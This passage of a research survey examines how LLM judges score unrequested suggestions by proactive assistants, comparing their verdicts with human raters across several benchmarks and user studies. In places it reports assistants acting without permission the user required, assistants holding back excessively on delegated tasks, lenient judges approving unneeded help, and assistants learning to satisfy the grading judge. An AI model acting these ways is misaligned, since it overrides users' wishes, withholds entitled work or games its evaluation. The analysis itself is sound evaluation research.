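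Observers can also give too much weight to visible signs. Avrahami, Fogarty and Hudson compared office workers' own reports with observers' estimates and found that a closed door significantly affected the estimates but had no effect on the reports. Do Not Disturb may mislead a rater in a similar way, because many people switch it on for the night and forget to turn it off, and the rater mistakes it for a deliberate request for quiet.

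Outside raters may agree with users more often when the verdict is coarse. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) compares users' ratings of their own satisfaction with ratings by people who read the same search conversations. Agreement rose sharply when the researchers merged "satisfied" and "highly satisfied". Much of the disagreement was therefore about degree, which favours an accept-or-reject verdict over a long scale. But these users had started the conversations themselves, so nobody was judging an interruption.

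### Users who want different things

Users differ, so even perfect observers would not produce one correct label for each moment. Fogarty and colleagues chose four people with similar jobs and offices, yet one reported being "highly interruptible" at 31.5% of the prompts and another at 6.6%. An assistant that suited the first would interrupt the second too often.

People who rate suggestions also disagree. In *Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions* (2024), annotators compared two systems that propose questions to users of business software. One annotator in a product role found the new system's questions more useful in 56.9% of comparisons and the older system's in 22.5%. One engineer preferred the new system's in 40.6% and the older system's in 50.0%. The two may not have compared the same questions, so some of this difference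 could come from the questions themselves.

*PARSE-Ego4D* (2024) has people rate suggestions for wearers of augmented-reality glasses. Agreement was 0.87 on whether a suggestion was sensible and 0.73 on whether it was helpful, where 1 is perfect. The study was small, and the researchers acknowledge that the suggestions did not draw on the personal data a real assistant would have. Raters can tell from the scene whether a suggestion makes sense, but whether it helps depends more on the wearer.

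Pei and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in HALO. They write that borderline outputs can be useful to some users and intrusive to others, and that their annotators' broadly similar backgrounds limit the range of preferences in the data. A judge trained on these labels would learn where this group separates useful outputs from intrusive ones. Adding annotators with similar backgrounds would make the labels more consistent without making them more representative. A majority vote, such as that of ProactiveBench's three annotators, reduces the effect of a careless verdict but discards the minority's preference.

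### Verdicts from a written persona

With personas, the grading standard can differ from user to user. *ProPerSim* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) simulates a home with one resident and an assistant, and repeats the simulation with 32 different residents. GPT-4o turns each resident's personality profile, age, interests and daily routines into personal grading instructions. One resident, a retired teacher, wants two or three suggestions a day and none during his afternoon nap. Another, a travelling artist, wants about two every three hours. A suggestion at 14:00 could therefore suit the artist but not the teacher.

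Every two and a half minutes, the assistant decides whether to suggest something. Gemini 2.0 Flash then plays the resident and scores the decision 0 or 1 on each of four criteria (personal preference, frequency, timing, and communication and safety), for a total of 0 to 4. The judge also sees a record of the day so far, so it can mark down a twentieth reminder that would have been fine on its own. HALO can't capture this effect of repetition because it resets its apps before each moment, but Proactivity-Gym simulates several days and measures trust, according to Pei and colleagues.

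To validate the ratings, three graduate students reviewed the judge's scores and reasons for all 32 residents and found 90.54% of the evaluations reasonable. Kim and colleagues conclude that the simulated users evaluate suggestions at a level comparable to humans. The check supports a weaker conclusion, because a reviewer who sees a score with a plausible explanation may call it reasonable even if they would have given a different score. Having the students rate the suggestions before seeing the judge's scores would have measured agreement directly. Even then, the result would show only that the judge had understood the persona, since there is no real retired teacher to ask whether the description predicts his reactions.

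The total score can also hide intrusiveness. During training, the assistant went from 24 suggestions an hour to about 6, which Kim and colleagues describe as more realistic and user-friendly. Their example residents want far fewer, from two a day to about two every two or three hours. The average score still rose to about 3.3 out of 4. This may be partly because a suggestion that fails on frequency can still get 3 points, which the researchers count as a successful intervention. In their illustration, a book recommendation that exceeds the resident's preferred frequency gets a 3.

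Majority opinion also shaped the choice of criteria. Kim and colleagues asked 353 people which of ten possible criteria were necessary and dropped two that fewer than half supported. One of these was that suggestions should not unnecessarily disrupt the user's concentration or ongoing activities. The criteria for frequency and timing partly cover this, but a large minority may have considered it necessary in its own right.

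### Matching what the user did next

*FingerTip 20K* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025; a different group from ProAgent's) records what people intended to do, instead of using raters or personas. For a month, 95 Android users opened a recording app when they were about to do something on their phones. They wrote their intention in one sentence, selected the kind of place they were in, and then did what they had intended. This produced 21,437 recordings.

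In the main test, the assistant receives the user's profile, the time, the kind of place and up to 20 earlier intentions, and must predict the new one. DeepSeek-V3, the judge, decides whether the prediction expresses the same intention as the recorded sentence. This is easier to judge than whether a suggestion was helpful, and the standard comes from the user at the time.

Twenty annotators who had not supplied any of the data guessed these intentions correctly in 30.3% of 400 cases. The best model without special training reached 12.8%, and a small model trained on the recordings reached 26.0%. An outside rater may therefore often be wrong about what a user wanted, even with a history of that user's intentions.

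But a correct prediction is not necessarily a welcome suggestion. Someone already about to order lunch saves at most a few taps when offered help ordering it. The most valuable suggestions often concern something the user would not otherwise have done. Suppose the user in the clinic has not seen the school's message and is about to photograph a prescription. Scoring against that intention would make alert A wrong and an offer to open the camera right.

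The recordings also include no moments when the assistant should stay silent, because each one begins with something the user wants to do. An assistant that made a suggestion every minute would lose no points for the ones made when none was needed. In one variation, the researchers counted a success if any of GPT-4.1's top three predictions matched, which raised its success rate from 7.2% to 11.1%. On a real phone, showing all three would add at least two suggestions that didn't match what the user was about to do.

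Yang and colleagues collected ratings from the users themselves for a separate task, in which the assistant carries out an explicit instruction. The users rated how well the assistant's steps matched their own habits, but were not asked whether they would have welcomed an unrequested suggestion.

Clicks raise a similar problem, because they show what people did with a suggestion, not necessarily what they thought of it. *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017) reports on Docear, a program that recommends research papers on request or automatically when it starts. Users gave both kinds of recommendation similar average ratings, between 2.8 and 2.9, but clicked on 9.14% of those they had requested and only 3.67% of those that appeared automatically. Even so, clicks and ratings were strongly correlated across the whole system, at 0.78.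 A plausible explanation for the gap in clicks is that people who ask for papers have time to look at them, while people who have just opened the program came to do something else. If so, the ratings mainly reflect the quality of the papers, while the clicks also reflect timing, and a judge trained to predict the ratings would not account for bad timing.

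## How closely judges agree with human raters

In published checks of judges for proactive suggestions, agreement with human raters ranges from chance level to 98%. Much of this range comes from differences in the judges' tasks. Some judges have to decide whether the user needed help at all, while others only compare a suggestion with a reference answer. The choice of agreement measure also affects the results, since not every check corrects for chance.

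### Judging all four cases

ProactiveBench tests judges on all four combinations of whether the user needs help and whether the assistant offers it. To collect human verdicts, Lu and colleagues had nine language models each propose a task for the same moment in a record of computer use. They kept the five proposals closest to one another in meaning, as measured by a program. Three computer science students ticked the proposals they would accept or chose "reject all". At some moments they decided only whether the user needed help. The majority verdict became the label.

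In one example, the user had been writing notes about sustainable brands, browsing a clothing shop's website and recording its prices. The assistant offered nothing, and all three annotators judged that to be wrong, so the example counts as a missed need.

This produced 1,760 labelled entries. Lu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,640 of them as their reward model and held out the other 120 for testing. They compared the reward model with four prompted judges: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. All of these models date from 2024, so the scores don't describe current ones.

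The paper reports percentages, which correspond exactly to whole-number counts out of 30 entries in each of the four cases. The table shows how many of each judge's verdicts matched the annotators' majority.

| Judge | Missed need | Warranted silence | Needed help | Unneeded help | All 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17 | 17 | 26 | 10 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 9 | 29 | 4 | 66 |
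| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 | 25 | 30 | 2 | 67 |
| Trained 8B reward model | 24 | 26 | 30 | 30 | 110 |

The judge should accept the assistant's output for warranted silence and needed help, and reject it for the other two categories. GPT-4o accepted 119 of the 120 outputs. Its perfect score on warranted silence doesn't show that it can recognise when silence is warranted, because it also accepted silence in 29 of the 30 cases where the user needed help. In the clinic example, a judge like this would probably approve the alert, the list of cafés and silence alike.

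Although the paper's judge prompt includes an instruction to minimise interruptions by accepting only valuable tasks, GPT-4o accepted all 30 unneeded offers. Lu and colleagues conclude that the prompted models can't infer what the user might need and tend to accept arbitrary help, even when it is very abstract.

### Why F1 hid the failure

GPT-4o has an F1 score of 67.04% on this test, which looks mediocre but usable. The annotators accepted 60 outputs and rejected 60. GPT-4o accepted all 60 that they accepted, plus 59 that they rejected. With TP for correct approvals, FP for false approvals and FN for wrongful rejections, this gives

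F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN) = 120 / (120 + 59 + 0) = 67.04%

A judge that accepted every suggestion without reading it would make one more false approval than GPT-4o and get almost the same F1 score, 120/180 or 66.7%.

F1 hides this because it measures only how well the judge identifies outputs that people accept. Correct rejections don't appear in the formula and help only by reducing false acceptances. If F1 were calculated for rejections instead, GPT-4o would score 3.3% and the trained model 91.5%. The usual F1 score also rises with the share of outputs that people accept. If that share is p, a judge that accepts everything scores 2p/(1 + p), which is 67% when people accept half the outputs and 86% when they accept three-quarters.

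Cohen's kappa exposes the problem. Because the annotators accepted exactly half the outputs, the expected chance agreement is 50% however often the judge approves. For GPT-4o and the trained model, the calculations are

kappa (GPT-4o) = (0.5083 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.02

kappa (trained model) = (0.9167 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.83

The next table gives the same calculation for every judge. The last two columns show how often each judge accepted what the annotators accepted and rejected what they rejected.

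| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa | Correct approval rate | Correct rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.8% | 67.0% | 0.02 | 100% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.3% | 63.2% | 0.17 | 71.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.0% | 58.5% | 0.10 | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.8% | 67.5% | 0.12 | 91.7% | 20.0% |
| Trained 8B reward model | 91.7% | 91.8% | 0.83 | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| Accepts everything | 50.0% | 66.7% | 0.00 | 100% | 0% |

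F1 also ranks the prompted judges in the wrong order. GPT-4o-mini has the highest kappa of the four, but its F1 score is lower than a judge would get by accepting everything. A tester choosing by F1 would pick Llama 3.1 70B, which accepted 48 of the 60 outputs it should have rejected.

### The tendency to approve

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) uses the term "agreeableness bias" when a judge has a high rate of correct approval but a low rate of correct rejection. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B both show this pattern on ProactiveBench.

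*Judging the Judges* (2024) offers a simple model of such leniency. Suppose a judge applies the standard correctly to a share c of the outputs and guesses on the rest, approving with probability g. Its correct approval rate a and correct rejection rate r are then

a = c + (1 − c)·g

r = c + (1 − c)·(1 − g)

Adding the two equations gives c = a + r − 1. For GPT-4o, c is about 0.02 and g is 1, which describes a judge that almost never applies the standard and approves whenever it guesses. For Llama 3.1 70B, c is 0.12 and g is 0.91. For GPT-4o-mini, c is 0.17 and g is 0.66. When people accept exactly half the outputs, as they did here, c equals kappa.

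The model's assumption that a judge is equally lenient towards offers and silence does not hold for Llama 3.1 8B, which accepted 55 of the 60 offers but only 15 of the 60 silences, largely regardless of whether the user needed help. Its main bias is towards offers, whereas GPT-4o approves both offers and silence.

If GPT-4o judged a benchmark, its bias would give nearly every assistant a near-perfect score, so the results couldn't show which was better. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, an assistant that always made suggestions would easily outscore one that never did, even on a day when the user needed nothing.

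Combining several judges doesn't remove a bias they share. *Beyond Consensus* finds ordinary voting insufficient. For example, if the four prompted judges voted on the 30 unneeded offers in ProactiveBench, and rejecting an offer took three votes, they would reject at most two. GPT-4o rejected none of the 30, so the other three judges would all have to reject the same offer, and Llama 3.1 70B rejected only two.

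If one judge's rejection were enough to reject an offer, the four judges would catch between 10 and 16 of the unneeded offers, depending on how much their rejections overlap. They would also reject four or five of the 30 offers that users needed. *Beyond Consensus* also tests a veto by a minority of judges and finds that the shared bias still limits it. As an alternative, it estimates the bias from human-labelled examples and corrects for it.

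### What the trained judge has and hasn't shown

The trained judge, a small model trained on 1,640 labels, reached a kappa of 0.83, which is a large improvement. But all ten of its errors involve silence. It accepted silence in six of the 30 cases where the user needed help and rejected it in four of the 30 cases where silence was right. Its kappa is 1 on the offers and 0.67 on the silences.

One possible reason is that the wording of an offer gives the judge clues beyond the context. In one failure that Lu and colleagues describe, the user only switches to a code editor, and the assistant says it can give coding tips if the user needs any. A judge could learn to reject such vague wording without working out whether the user needed help. When the assistant stays silent, the judge has no wording to assess and has to rely on the context.

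The labels also leave out an important kind of mistake, an offer that misses the user's real need, like the list of cafés at 14:20. The paper defines unneeded help as an offer made when the user needs nothing, and needed help as an offer the user accepts, so this mistake fits neither definition. The test therefore doesn't show whether the judge can tell a useful alert from an irrelevant one when the user needs help.

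The paper treats "reject all" as a sign that the user needed nothing, but the annotators' instructions also allow it when none of the five proposals is appropriate. Some cases of "unneeded help" may therefore be moments when the user needed something the proposals didn't offer. The annotators also saw the five proposals side by side, which may have made weak ones stand out, whereas the judge saw one at a time.

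Two details of the test may have favoured the trained judge. Lu and colleagues split the labelled entries at random, and several entries could concern the same moment. If one went into the training data and another into the test, the judge may already have learned that the user wanted no help at that moment. The researchers also discarded the proposals that differed most from the others, so the test contained fewer unusual proposals than a real assistant might make.

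The sample is also small. A judge that is right on 30 out of 30 cases could still have an error rate of nearly 10% on similar ones. Across all 120 entries, the margin of error puts the judge's accuracy between about 85% and 95%, and its kappa between about 0.7 and 0.9.

Lu and colleagues report that their annotators agreed 91.67% of the time on the test set, the same figure as the judge's accuracy. This doesn't show that the judge matches the majority as often as a person does, because the first figure compares annotators with each other and the second compares the judge with their majority. The paper doesn't explain how it calculates agreement among three people. If 91.67% means that all three agreed on 110 of the 120 entries, the average annotator matched the majority 97% of the time. If it is the average over pairs of annotators, the average annotator matched the majority 96% of the time.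 Both are higher than the judge's 92%, although each annotator's own vote helped determine the majority, which raises the annotators' scores.

Training worked less well with HALO's labels. The judges trained on them probably did little better than accepting every suggestion would have, perhaps because the labels depend on finer distinctions of timing, evidence and permission.

### Giving the judge's verdicts to the assistant

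Lu and colleagues used the trained judge to score assistants on 233 events from real computer use. It accepted 48.15% of GPT-4o's offers and 35.28% of GPT-4o-mini's. If GPT-4o had judged these offers as it did those in the test, both figures would have been close to 100%.

The researchers also tried using the judge to improve the assistants. Each assistant drafted a suggestion, received the judge's feedback and produced a final version. The table shows results for assistants that made one suggestion at a time. The false-alarm rate is the share of suggestions that the judge rejects.

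| Assistant | False alarms, before → after | Recall, before → after | F1, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.73% → 36.46% | 100% → 55.45% | 52.15% → 59.22% |
| GPT-4o | 51.85% → 44.74% | 98.11% → 56.76% | 64.60% → 56.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.84% → 57.41% | 98.86% → 77.08% | 55.06% → 54.81% |

After receiving feedback, the assistants tended to stop making offers, so they made fewer unwanted ones but missed many more needs. Only GPT-4o-mini's F1 score improved. Lu and colleagues write that Llama's score also improved markedly, but it fell slightly in their figures.

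When the assistants could make up to three suggestions at once, feedback had little effect on the two GPT models. Llama's false-alarm rate fell from 47.21% to 38.42%, while its recall fell only from 100% to 95.12%. Acceptance is easier in this setting because a set of suggestions counts as accepted if the judge accepts any one of them.

The same judge gave the feedback and graded the final output, so the lower false-alarm rates show that the assistants learned to satisfy this judge. They don't show whether users would also have been happier. The recall figures after feedback are especially uncertain, because the feedback made the assistants stay silent more often, and all of the judge's errors in the earlier test were in cases where the assistant stayed silent.

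### Comparing a suggestion with an answer key

A judge has an easier task when someone has already decided what help the user needs. *ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant for wearable devices that keeps track of things the user may want to do later. For example, if a user runs out of oat milk and passes a grocery store days later, the assistant should offer a reminder at the store.

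The benchmark has four versions of each scenario. In one, the user still needs something and can act on it. In the other three, the need never arose, the user has already dealt with it, or the user cannot act on it now. The assistant should speak only in the first version.

The judge, GPT-5-mini, receives the earlier event, the current one, the intention the assistant should have recognised, and the assistant's response. It checks whether the response refers to the same action and specific matter. Generic reminders don't count, and the timing has to fit the timestamps. The prompt has no criterion for whether the user would welcome the reminder, because the scenario already determines whether help is appropriate.

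To check GPT-5-mini as a judge, Xu and colleagues sampled 100 responses, 20 from each of five types of assistant. Two annotators who had not helped build the benchmark evaluated them without seeing the judge's verdicts. GPT-5-mini's verdicts matched one annotator's in 95.7% of cases and the other's in 94.8%, an average of 95.3%. The annotators agreed with each other in 93.9%.

These differences are tiny. The reported percentages aren't whole numbers, as they would be with 100 verdicts, but they fit a total of 115, perhaps because some responses covered several intentions. If there were 115 verdicts, the judge agreed with one annotator on 110 and the other on 109, and the annotators agreed with each other on 108. The judge agreed with each annotator about as often as they agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that it was more reliable than they were.

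Every sampled response contained assistance, so the check doesn't show how well GPT-5-mini judges silence. This matters little for the benchmark's own scores, because a fixed rule marks silence as correct or incorrect depending on the version of the scenario. But a tester who wanted GPT-5-mini to judge when silence was right couldn't rely on the 95.3% figure.

The 95.3% agreement also includes agreement by chance, and Xu and colleagues don't report how many responses the annotators accepted. If the judge and the annotators each accepted half, kappa would be about 0.91. If they each accepted 95%, it would be only about 0.5.

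ProactiveMobile's judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also works from reference answers. Kong and colleagues report in a footnote that it was 98% consistent with human experts, but they give neither the number of outputs nor the share that the experts accepted. The best assistant succeeds on only 20.82% of the benchmark's test cases, and one untrained model on 1.61%. On the untrained model's outputs, a judge that rejected everything would also have been right about 98% of the time. The reported figure could therefore reflect an excellent judge or a sample in which nearly every answer was plainly wrong.

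Kong and colleagues don't use the judge to measure false triggers, which a program can count.

*PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that watch a series of screenshots and predict what the user will want to do next. Three people list the intentions they can infer, and the answer key consists of those that at least two of them name. Gemini 3 Flash then compares the assistant's predictions with the key and checks whether they suit the user's profile. When the key is empty, every prediction counts as false.

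Chai and colleagues report no comparison between the judge's verdicts and those of human raters. They do report that human evaluators who performed the assistant's task achieved 98.76% precision and 89.67% recall. If the same judge graded their answers, it can recognise most good matches, but these scores don't show how often it also accepts a poor match from a model.

### When similar percentages mean different things

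*iPrefBench* (2026) tests phone assistants on personalised tasks that users have requested. Two annotators each checked 50 different records of an assistant's attempts. The benchmark's judge agreed with them on 95.7% of individual grading criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. On whether the assistant had obtained the information it needed from the user, agreement was 95.2%, with a kappa of 0.90.

The judge and the human annotators agreed 93.9% of the time on the number of extra requests the assistant made, with a kappa of 0.82, the lowest of the four reported. Of the four measures, this one is closest to measuring whether an assistant bothers the user, although the user had started the task. No two annotators checked the same record, so there is no figure for agreement between people to compare with the judge's agreement with them.

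Scores with more than two levels can make agreement look better than it is. *ProactBench* compares GPT-5.4's verdicts of pass, partial or fail with human consensus on 45 items from conversations. The two matched exactly on 29 items (64.4%) and were within one step on 42 (93.3%), but a judge that always answered "partial" would be within one step of the human consensus on every item.

The researchers chose the original 60 items so that the judge's three verdicts appeared about equally often. If the 45 consensus items have a similar mix, chance agreement is about one-third and kappa is roughly 0.47. This is much lower than the results for matching an answer key, although deciding between "partial" and a neighbouring grade is harder than giving a yes or no.

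The table sets these checks side by side. The kappa values for ProactiveBench and ProactBench are the ones calculated here.

| Source | What the judge decides | Sample checked by people | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, prompted GPT-4o | whether the user would accept an offer or silence | 120 entries | kappa | about 0.02 |
| Lu and colleagues, trained model | the same | 120 entries | kappa | about 0.83 |
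| Xu and colleagues | whether help matches the intended reminder | 100 responses | raw agreement | 95.3% on average |
| Kong and colleagues | whether commands match a reference answer | size not given | raw agreement | 98% |
| Chai and colleagues | whether predictions match intentions people listed | none reported | none | none |
| *iPrefBench* | whether an assistant completed a requested, personalised task | 100 records | raw agreement; kappa | 97.0%; 0.94 |
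| *ProactBench* | whether a reply in a conversation passes, partly passes or fails | 45 consensus items | exact agreement; kappa | 64.4%; roughly 0.47 |

The three highest figures come from judges that checked an answer against something already specified or how well an assistant had carried out a request. These figures are poor guides to how well a judge can decide whether an unrequested suggestion was needed. Only the ProactiveBench test covers that decision both when the assistant makes a suggestion and when it stays silent, and its results range from almost no skill to a high kappa, depending on the judge. KnowU-Bench's check on 26 trajectories gives no separate result for proactive tasks.

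### Leniency differs between models

Some judges are stricter than human raters. Xu and colleagues repeated their check with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which agreed with one annotator on 95.7% of verdicts and with the other on 89.6%. In most of the disagreements, Luna rejected a response that GPT-5-mini and the annotators had accepted. Replacing GPT-5-mini with Luna would therefore lower the assistants' scores even if their responses stayed the same.

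*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) finds a similar contrast on requested phone tasks. It compares judges built on five language models with human labels for 931 records of assistants at work. Different models fail in opposite ways, though a screen that only looks right can mislead all of them. More elaborate judging methods don't consistently beat a simple one that shows the model a selection of screenshots. In an experiment using judges to train an assistant, the judge that was better at avoiding false approvals produced the more successful assistant.

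Reporting only correlations can hide the fact that one judge is more lenient than another. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), which introduces the simulation Proactivity-Gym, compares two judges on 2,070 records, without human ratings as a standard. On one measure their scores had a correlation of 0.92, but Gemini 3.8 Flash gave an average of 0.597 and Qwen 3.8-27B gave 0.427. The mean absolute difference was the same size as the mean difference, so Gemini almost never gave the lower score. The two judges would rank assistants similarly, but a developer who required a score of at least 0.5 before release could get opposite answers from them.

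## Approving correct help that the user would not want

In ProactiveBench, GPT-4o approved offers of help that the user did not need. Output C in the clinic is harder to catch than those offers, because the reply to the school may be correct and its only fault is the missing permission. Alert A is similar when the school's deadline is 16:00, because its content is correct but it comes too early.

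To reject either output, the judge has to connect it with a fact stated elsewhere in the prompt, such as a permission or a deadline. A judge that treats all correct, relevant help as welcome will approve both. This failure matters because assistants often produce such outputs. Among the outputs that Pei and colleagues' annotators rejected, 61% were premature, excessive or both.

### Four scores for one assistant

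Proactivity-Gym, the simulation in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, scores the quality of the work separately from the user's trust, so it can show whether a judge confuses the two. It has 124 tasks across ten scenarios, each covering 7 to 10 simulated days of someone's work or private life. Each scenario has three versions of the user: the Reviewer, who wants to approve changes; the Planner, who lets the assistant prepare work within the task; and the Operator, who delegates specified actions. In a shopping scenario, the user needs a monitor and a cable that together cost £160. Ordering them without asking is right for the Operator but an overreach for the Reviewer and the Planner.

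The researchers tested nine models in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and memory). They ran 23 of the possible combinations, each 90 times (ten scenarios, three personas, three repetitions). A fixed program decides whether the simulated user approves a request, and a language model only phrases the answer, so the assistant can't gain extra permission by being persuasive.

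Each run receives four scores:

- Task capability, from 0 to 100, combines rule-based checks with a judge's ratings of whether the work is correct, supported by evidence, complete and usable. The researchers tell the judge not to deduct anything for bad timing or missing permission.
- Temporal allocation covers one moment in each scenario when two tasks compete. The assistant gets credit only if it attends to the urgent task and explicitly postpones the other.
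- Depth alignment is the share of tasks in which the assistant goes exactly as far as it should, given the persona and any approvals so far.
- Judged trust, from 1 to 5, is a judge's view of how far the persona would trust the assistant. The judge reads the whole interaction up to the end of a task and rates understandability, technical competence, reliability, personal attachment and faith in the assistant's future performance.

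The researchers average the scores of their two judges, Qwen and Gemini. Under this scheme, output C would score high on capability but fail on depth. The judges' trust score shows whether they penalize that failure.

The timing score measures something narrower than whether an interruption is welcome. An assistant that handles the urgent task and sensibly says nothing about the other gets no credit. The assistants picked the urgent task 44.32% of the time but explicitly postponed the other only 10.8% of the time. The two judges agreed on 89.7% of the combined verdicts, but kappa was only 0.44, because both rarely gave credit and would often have agreed by chance.

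### What judged trust follows

Across individual runs, judged trust correlated at 0.70 with task capability but only 0.23 with depth alignment. Capability correlated weakly with depth alignment (0.34) and with timing (0.31), so an assistant that works well does not reliably hold back when it should. The researchers conclude that model judges often conflate capability with trust and accept misaligned depth. Claude Opus 5, for example, averaged 4.72 for understandability and 4.60 for competence, although it chose the right depth in only 52.4% of tasks.

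The Qwen 3.5 models show the same pattern. In the Codex harness, the 27B version scored 42.90 on capability and the 2B version scored 14.41. Judged trust was 3.46 for the 27B version and 2.13 for the 2B version, but their depth alignment differed by only three percentage points.

Part of this link comes from the judge's questions. Technical competence is one of the five ratings, so capable assistants should score higher on judged trust. None of the five definitions mentions permission. Understandability means an observer can predict the system's behaviour, and reliability means repeated, consistent functioning. An assistant that always answered the school without asking would be predictable, accurate and consistent, so a judge that followed the definitions literally could give it high marks on three of the five ratings. But the researchers also ask the judge to take the persona's perspective,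 so a Reviewer's wish to approve changes should still count.

Comparisons within a single model complicate the researchers' conclusion.

| Model | Harness | Task capability | Depth alignment | Judged trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Luna | Codex | 40.12 | 47.50% | 3.66 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | OpenClaw | 51.05 | 46.08% | 3.57 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Codex | 49.96 | 51.25% | 3.99 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | OpenClaw | 57.37 | 51.55% | 3.95 |
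| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 53.30 | 50.91% | 3.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | OpenClaw | 56.70 | 50.15% | 3.86 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 62.74 | 54.27% | 4.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 67.38 | 50.49% | 4.15 |

All four models were more capable in OpenClaw, yet judged trust was slightly lower for each. Opus 5 had the largest drops in both trust and depth alignment. More reasoning raised GPT 5.6 Sol's capability from 50.0 to 58.9 but its judged trust only from 3.99 to 4.06. Much of the 0.70 correlation may therefore reflect differences between strong and weak models. Strong models may also explain themselves more clearly and make fewer blunders, which a judge could reasonably reward.

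Averages can also hide how weakly judged trust is related to depth alignment in individual runs. Across the averages of the 23 combinations, the two have a correlation of about 0.79, because stronger models tend to do somewhat better on both. A tester who looked only at these averages might mistake judged trust for a good measure of depth alignment in a particular run.

### How people reacted to one overstep

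The researchers also recruited 30 students and professionals who were familiar with language models. Each read four logs of an assistant's behaviour over a simulated week, imagined being the user, and rated their trust in the assistant from 1 to 5 at days 2, 4 and 7. Every task in the logs ended correctly, but the logs differed in whether the assistant respected the user's wishes about asking first.

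In one log, the user takes a language class and tells the assistant to always get confirmation before adding a review session. On day 2 the assistant asks, waits and adds the session. On day 4 it adds a 15-minute session in a free slot and tells the user afterwards. The user can delete the session at any time.

Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when a misaligned action followed an aligned one, but rose by only 1.27 points when the assistant returned to aligned behaviour. In the log with one misaligned action between two aligned ones, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the final action 4.71 out of 5 for appropriateness. A judge that graded only the final action would miss this loss of trust.

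Participants also chose between pairs of assistants. When the content was equally good, they chose the one that respected the user's wishes in 88.3% of comparisons. When that assistant had left out a detail, such as the translation of one phrase, they still chose it in 68.3% of comparisons if the user required approval, but in only 15.0% if the user had delegated the task. They tolerated an assistant that asked needlessly much more readily than one that acted without asking.

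### Whether the judges and the participants can be compared

The researchers see a substantial discrepancy between how people and models perceive trust. Their evidence suggests this gap but doesn't measure it, because the judges rated the simulation's runs rather than the four logs the participants rated.

People and judges rated different material, which would produce different results even if they thought alike. In the participants' logs, the work was always correct, so depth was the main thing that could change their trust. In the simulation, average capability ranged from 14 to 67, which was a good reason for trust to vary. People also care about correctness. In a separate set of comparisons, they preferred the assistant with correct work 92.2% of the time. If they had rated the simulation's runs, their trust might also have followed capability more closely than depth.

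The questions also differed. Participants gave one overall rating, guided by the five aspects of trust, while the judges rated each aspect separately. Participants saw the user's demand for confirmation at the top of the survey page and again in the log. They were also reminded of their earlier rating and asked whether the assistant had been right to go ahead. This made the overstep hard to miss, whereas a judge has to notice it unprompted in a long simulation log.

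The kind of misalignment matters most for output C. When the simulated user had fully delegated a task, the assistants made no valid attempt to carry it out in 77.21% of cases. Much of the misaligned depth in the simulation was therefore excessive caution, which participants often forgave in the paired comparisons. A judge that still gave such runs high trust might agree with many people. However, one participant stopped trusting an assistant that asked twice more after the user had told it not to ask.

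To test this directly, researchers could give the judges the same four logs and the same overall question, then check whether their ratings also fell by about 1.86 points. They could also have the judges rate pairs of logs that differ only in whether the assistant asked first.

### Help at a pause and help during work

Timing can matter more to people than the quality of the work. In three further scenarios, the 30 participants accepted correct help in 26.7% of cases when it competed with their current task. They accepted help prepared overnight in 97.8% of cases, even when it needed correcting in the morning. A judge that scored only the content would rank the competing help higher, contrary to the participants' choices.

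Studies with programmers show a similar preference in actual use. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional developers for five working days. An AI assistant offered code-quality suggestions at three points in their work. Developers engaged with 52% of the 155 offers made after they committed changes, which usually marks the end of a unit of work. They engaged with 31% of the 39 offers made after they declined an edit by the AI, and dismissed 62%. One developer compared these offers to advertising.

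These figures don't isolate timing, because the suggestions also differed. The assistant offered to review finished code after a commit, but after a declined edit it offered more help with something the developer had just turned down. In earlier interviews, however, Kuo and colleagues found that developers often rejected suggestions because they were switching tasks, not because they disapproved of the content. A judge trained on those rejections could wrongly learn that the suggestions were poor.

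*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) reports 398 unrequested interventions by a programming assistant. Users engaged with 53.3% and ignored 34.7%, while 12.1% disrupted their work. Intervening between subtasks was the most effective approach overall. When the assistant intervened because users had written a comment or selected code, it often misread their intentions and disrupted them. As in the five-day study, different triggers could produce different messages.

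*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) came closer to varying only the timing of help. Thirty-two people answered general-knowledge questions while a program used their skin conductance and mouse movements to estimate whether they were struggling. The same language model supplied explanations under three timing rules. The first adjusted the timing to the user's apparent need, the second did the reverse, and the third adjusted it at random. Under the first rule, accuracy rose from 41% to 62%, the share of missed needs fell from 50.9% to 22.9%, and users accepted help most often. But the rules could also change how often help appeared, so some of the improvement may come from users receiving more help.

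The participants in this experiment benefited from help in the middle of a difficult question rather than at a pause. Waiting for a pause can also make help come too late, as with alert B, which comes only when the appointment ends. A judge therefore has to weigh what the user is doing against how long the help can be delayed.

### Ten acceptable reminders

Even perfect verdicts on individual suggestions can miss the burden of a whole day. Suppose an assistant sends ten equally useful reminders, each worth 5 points to the user. The first interruption costs the user 1 point, the second 2, and so on, as the user becomes more annoyed. After n reminders, the total value is

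V(n) = 5n − (1 + 2 + … + n) = 5n − n(n + 1)/2

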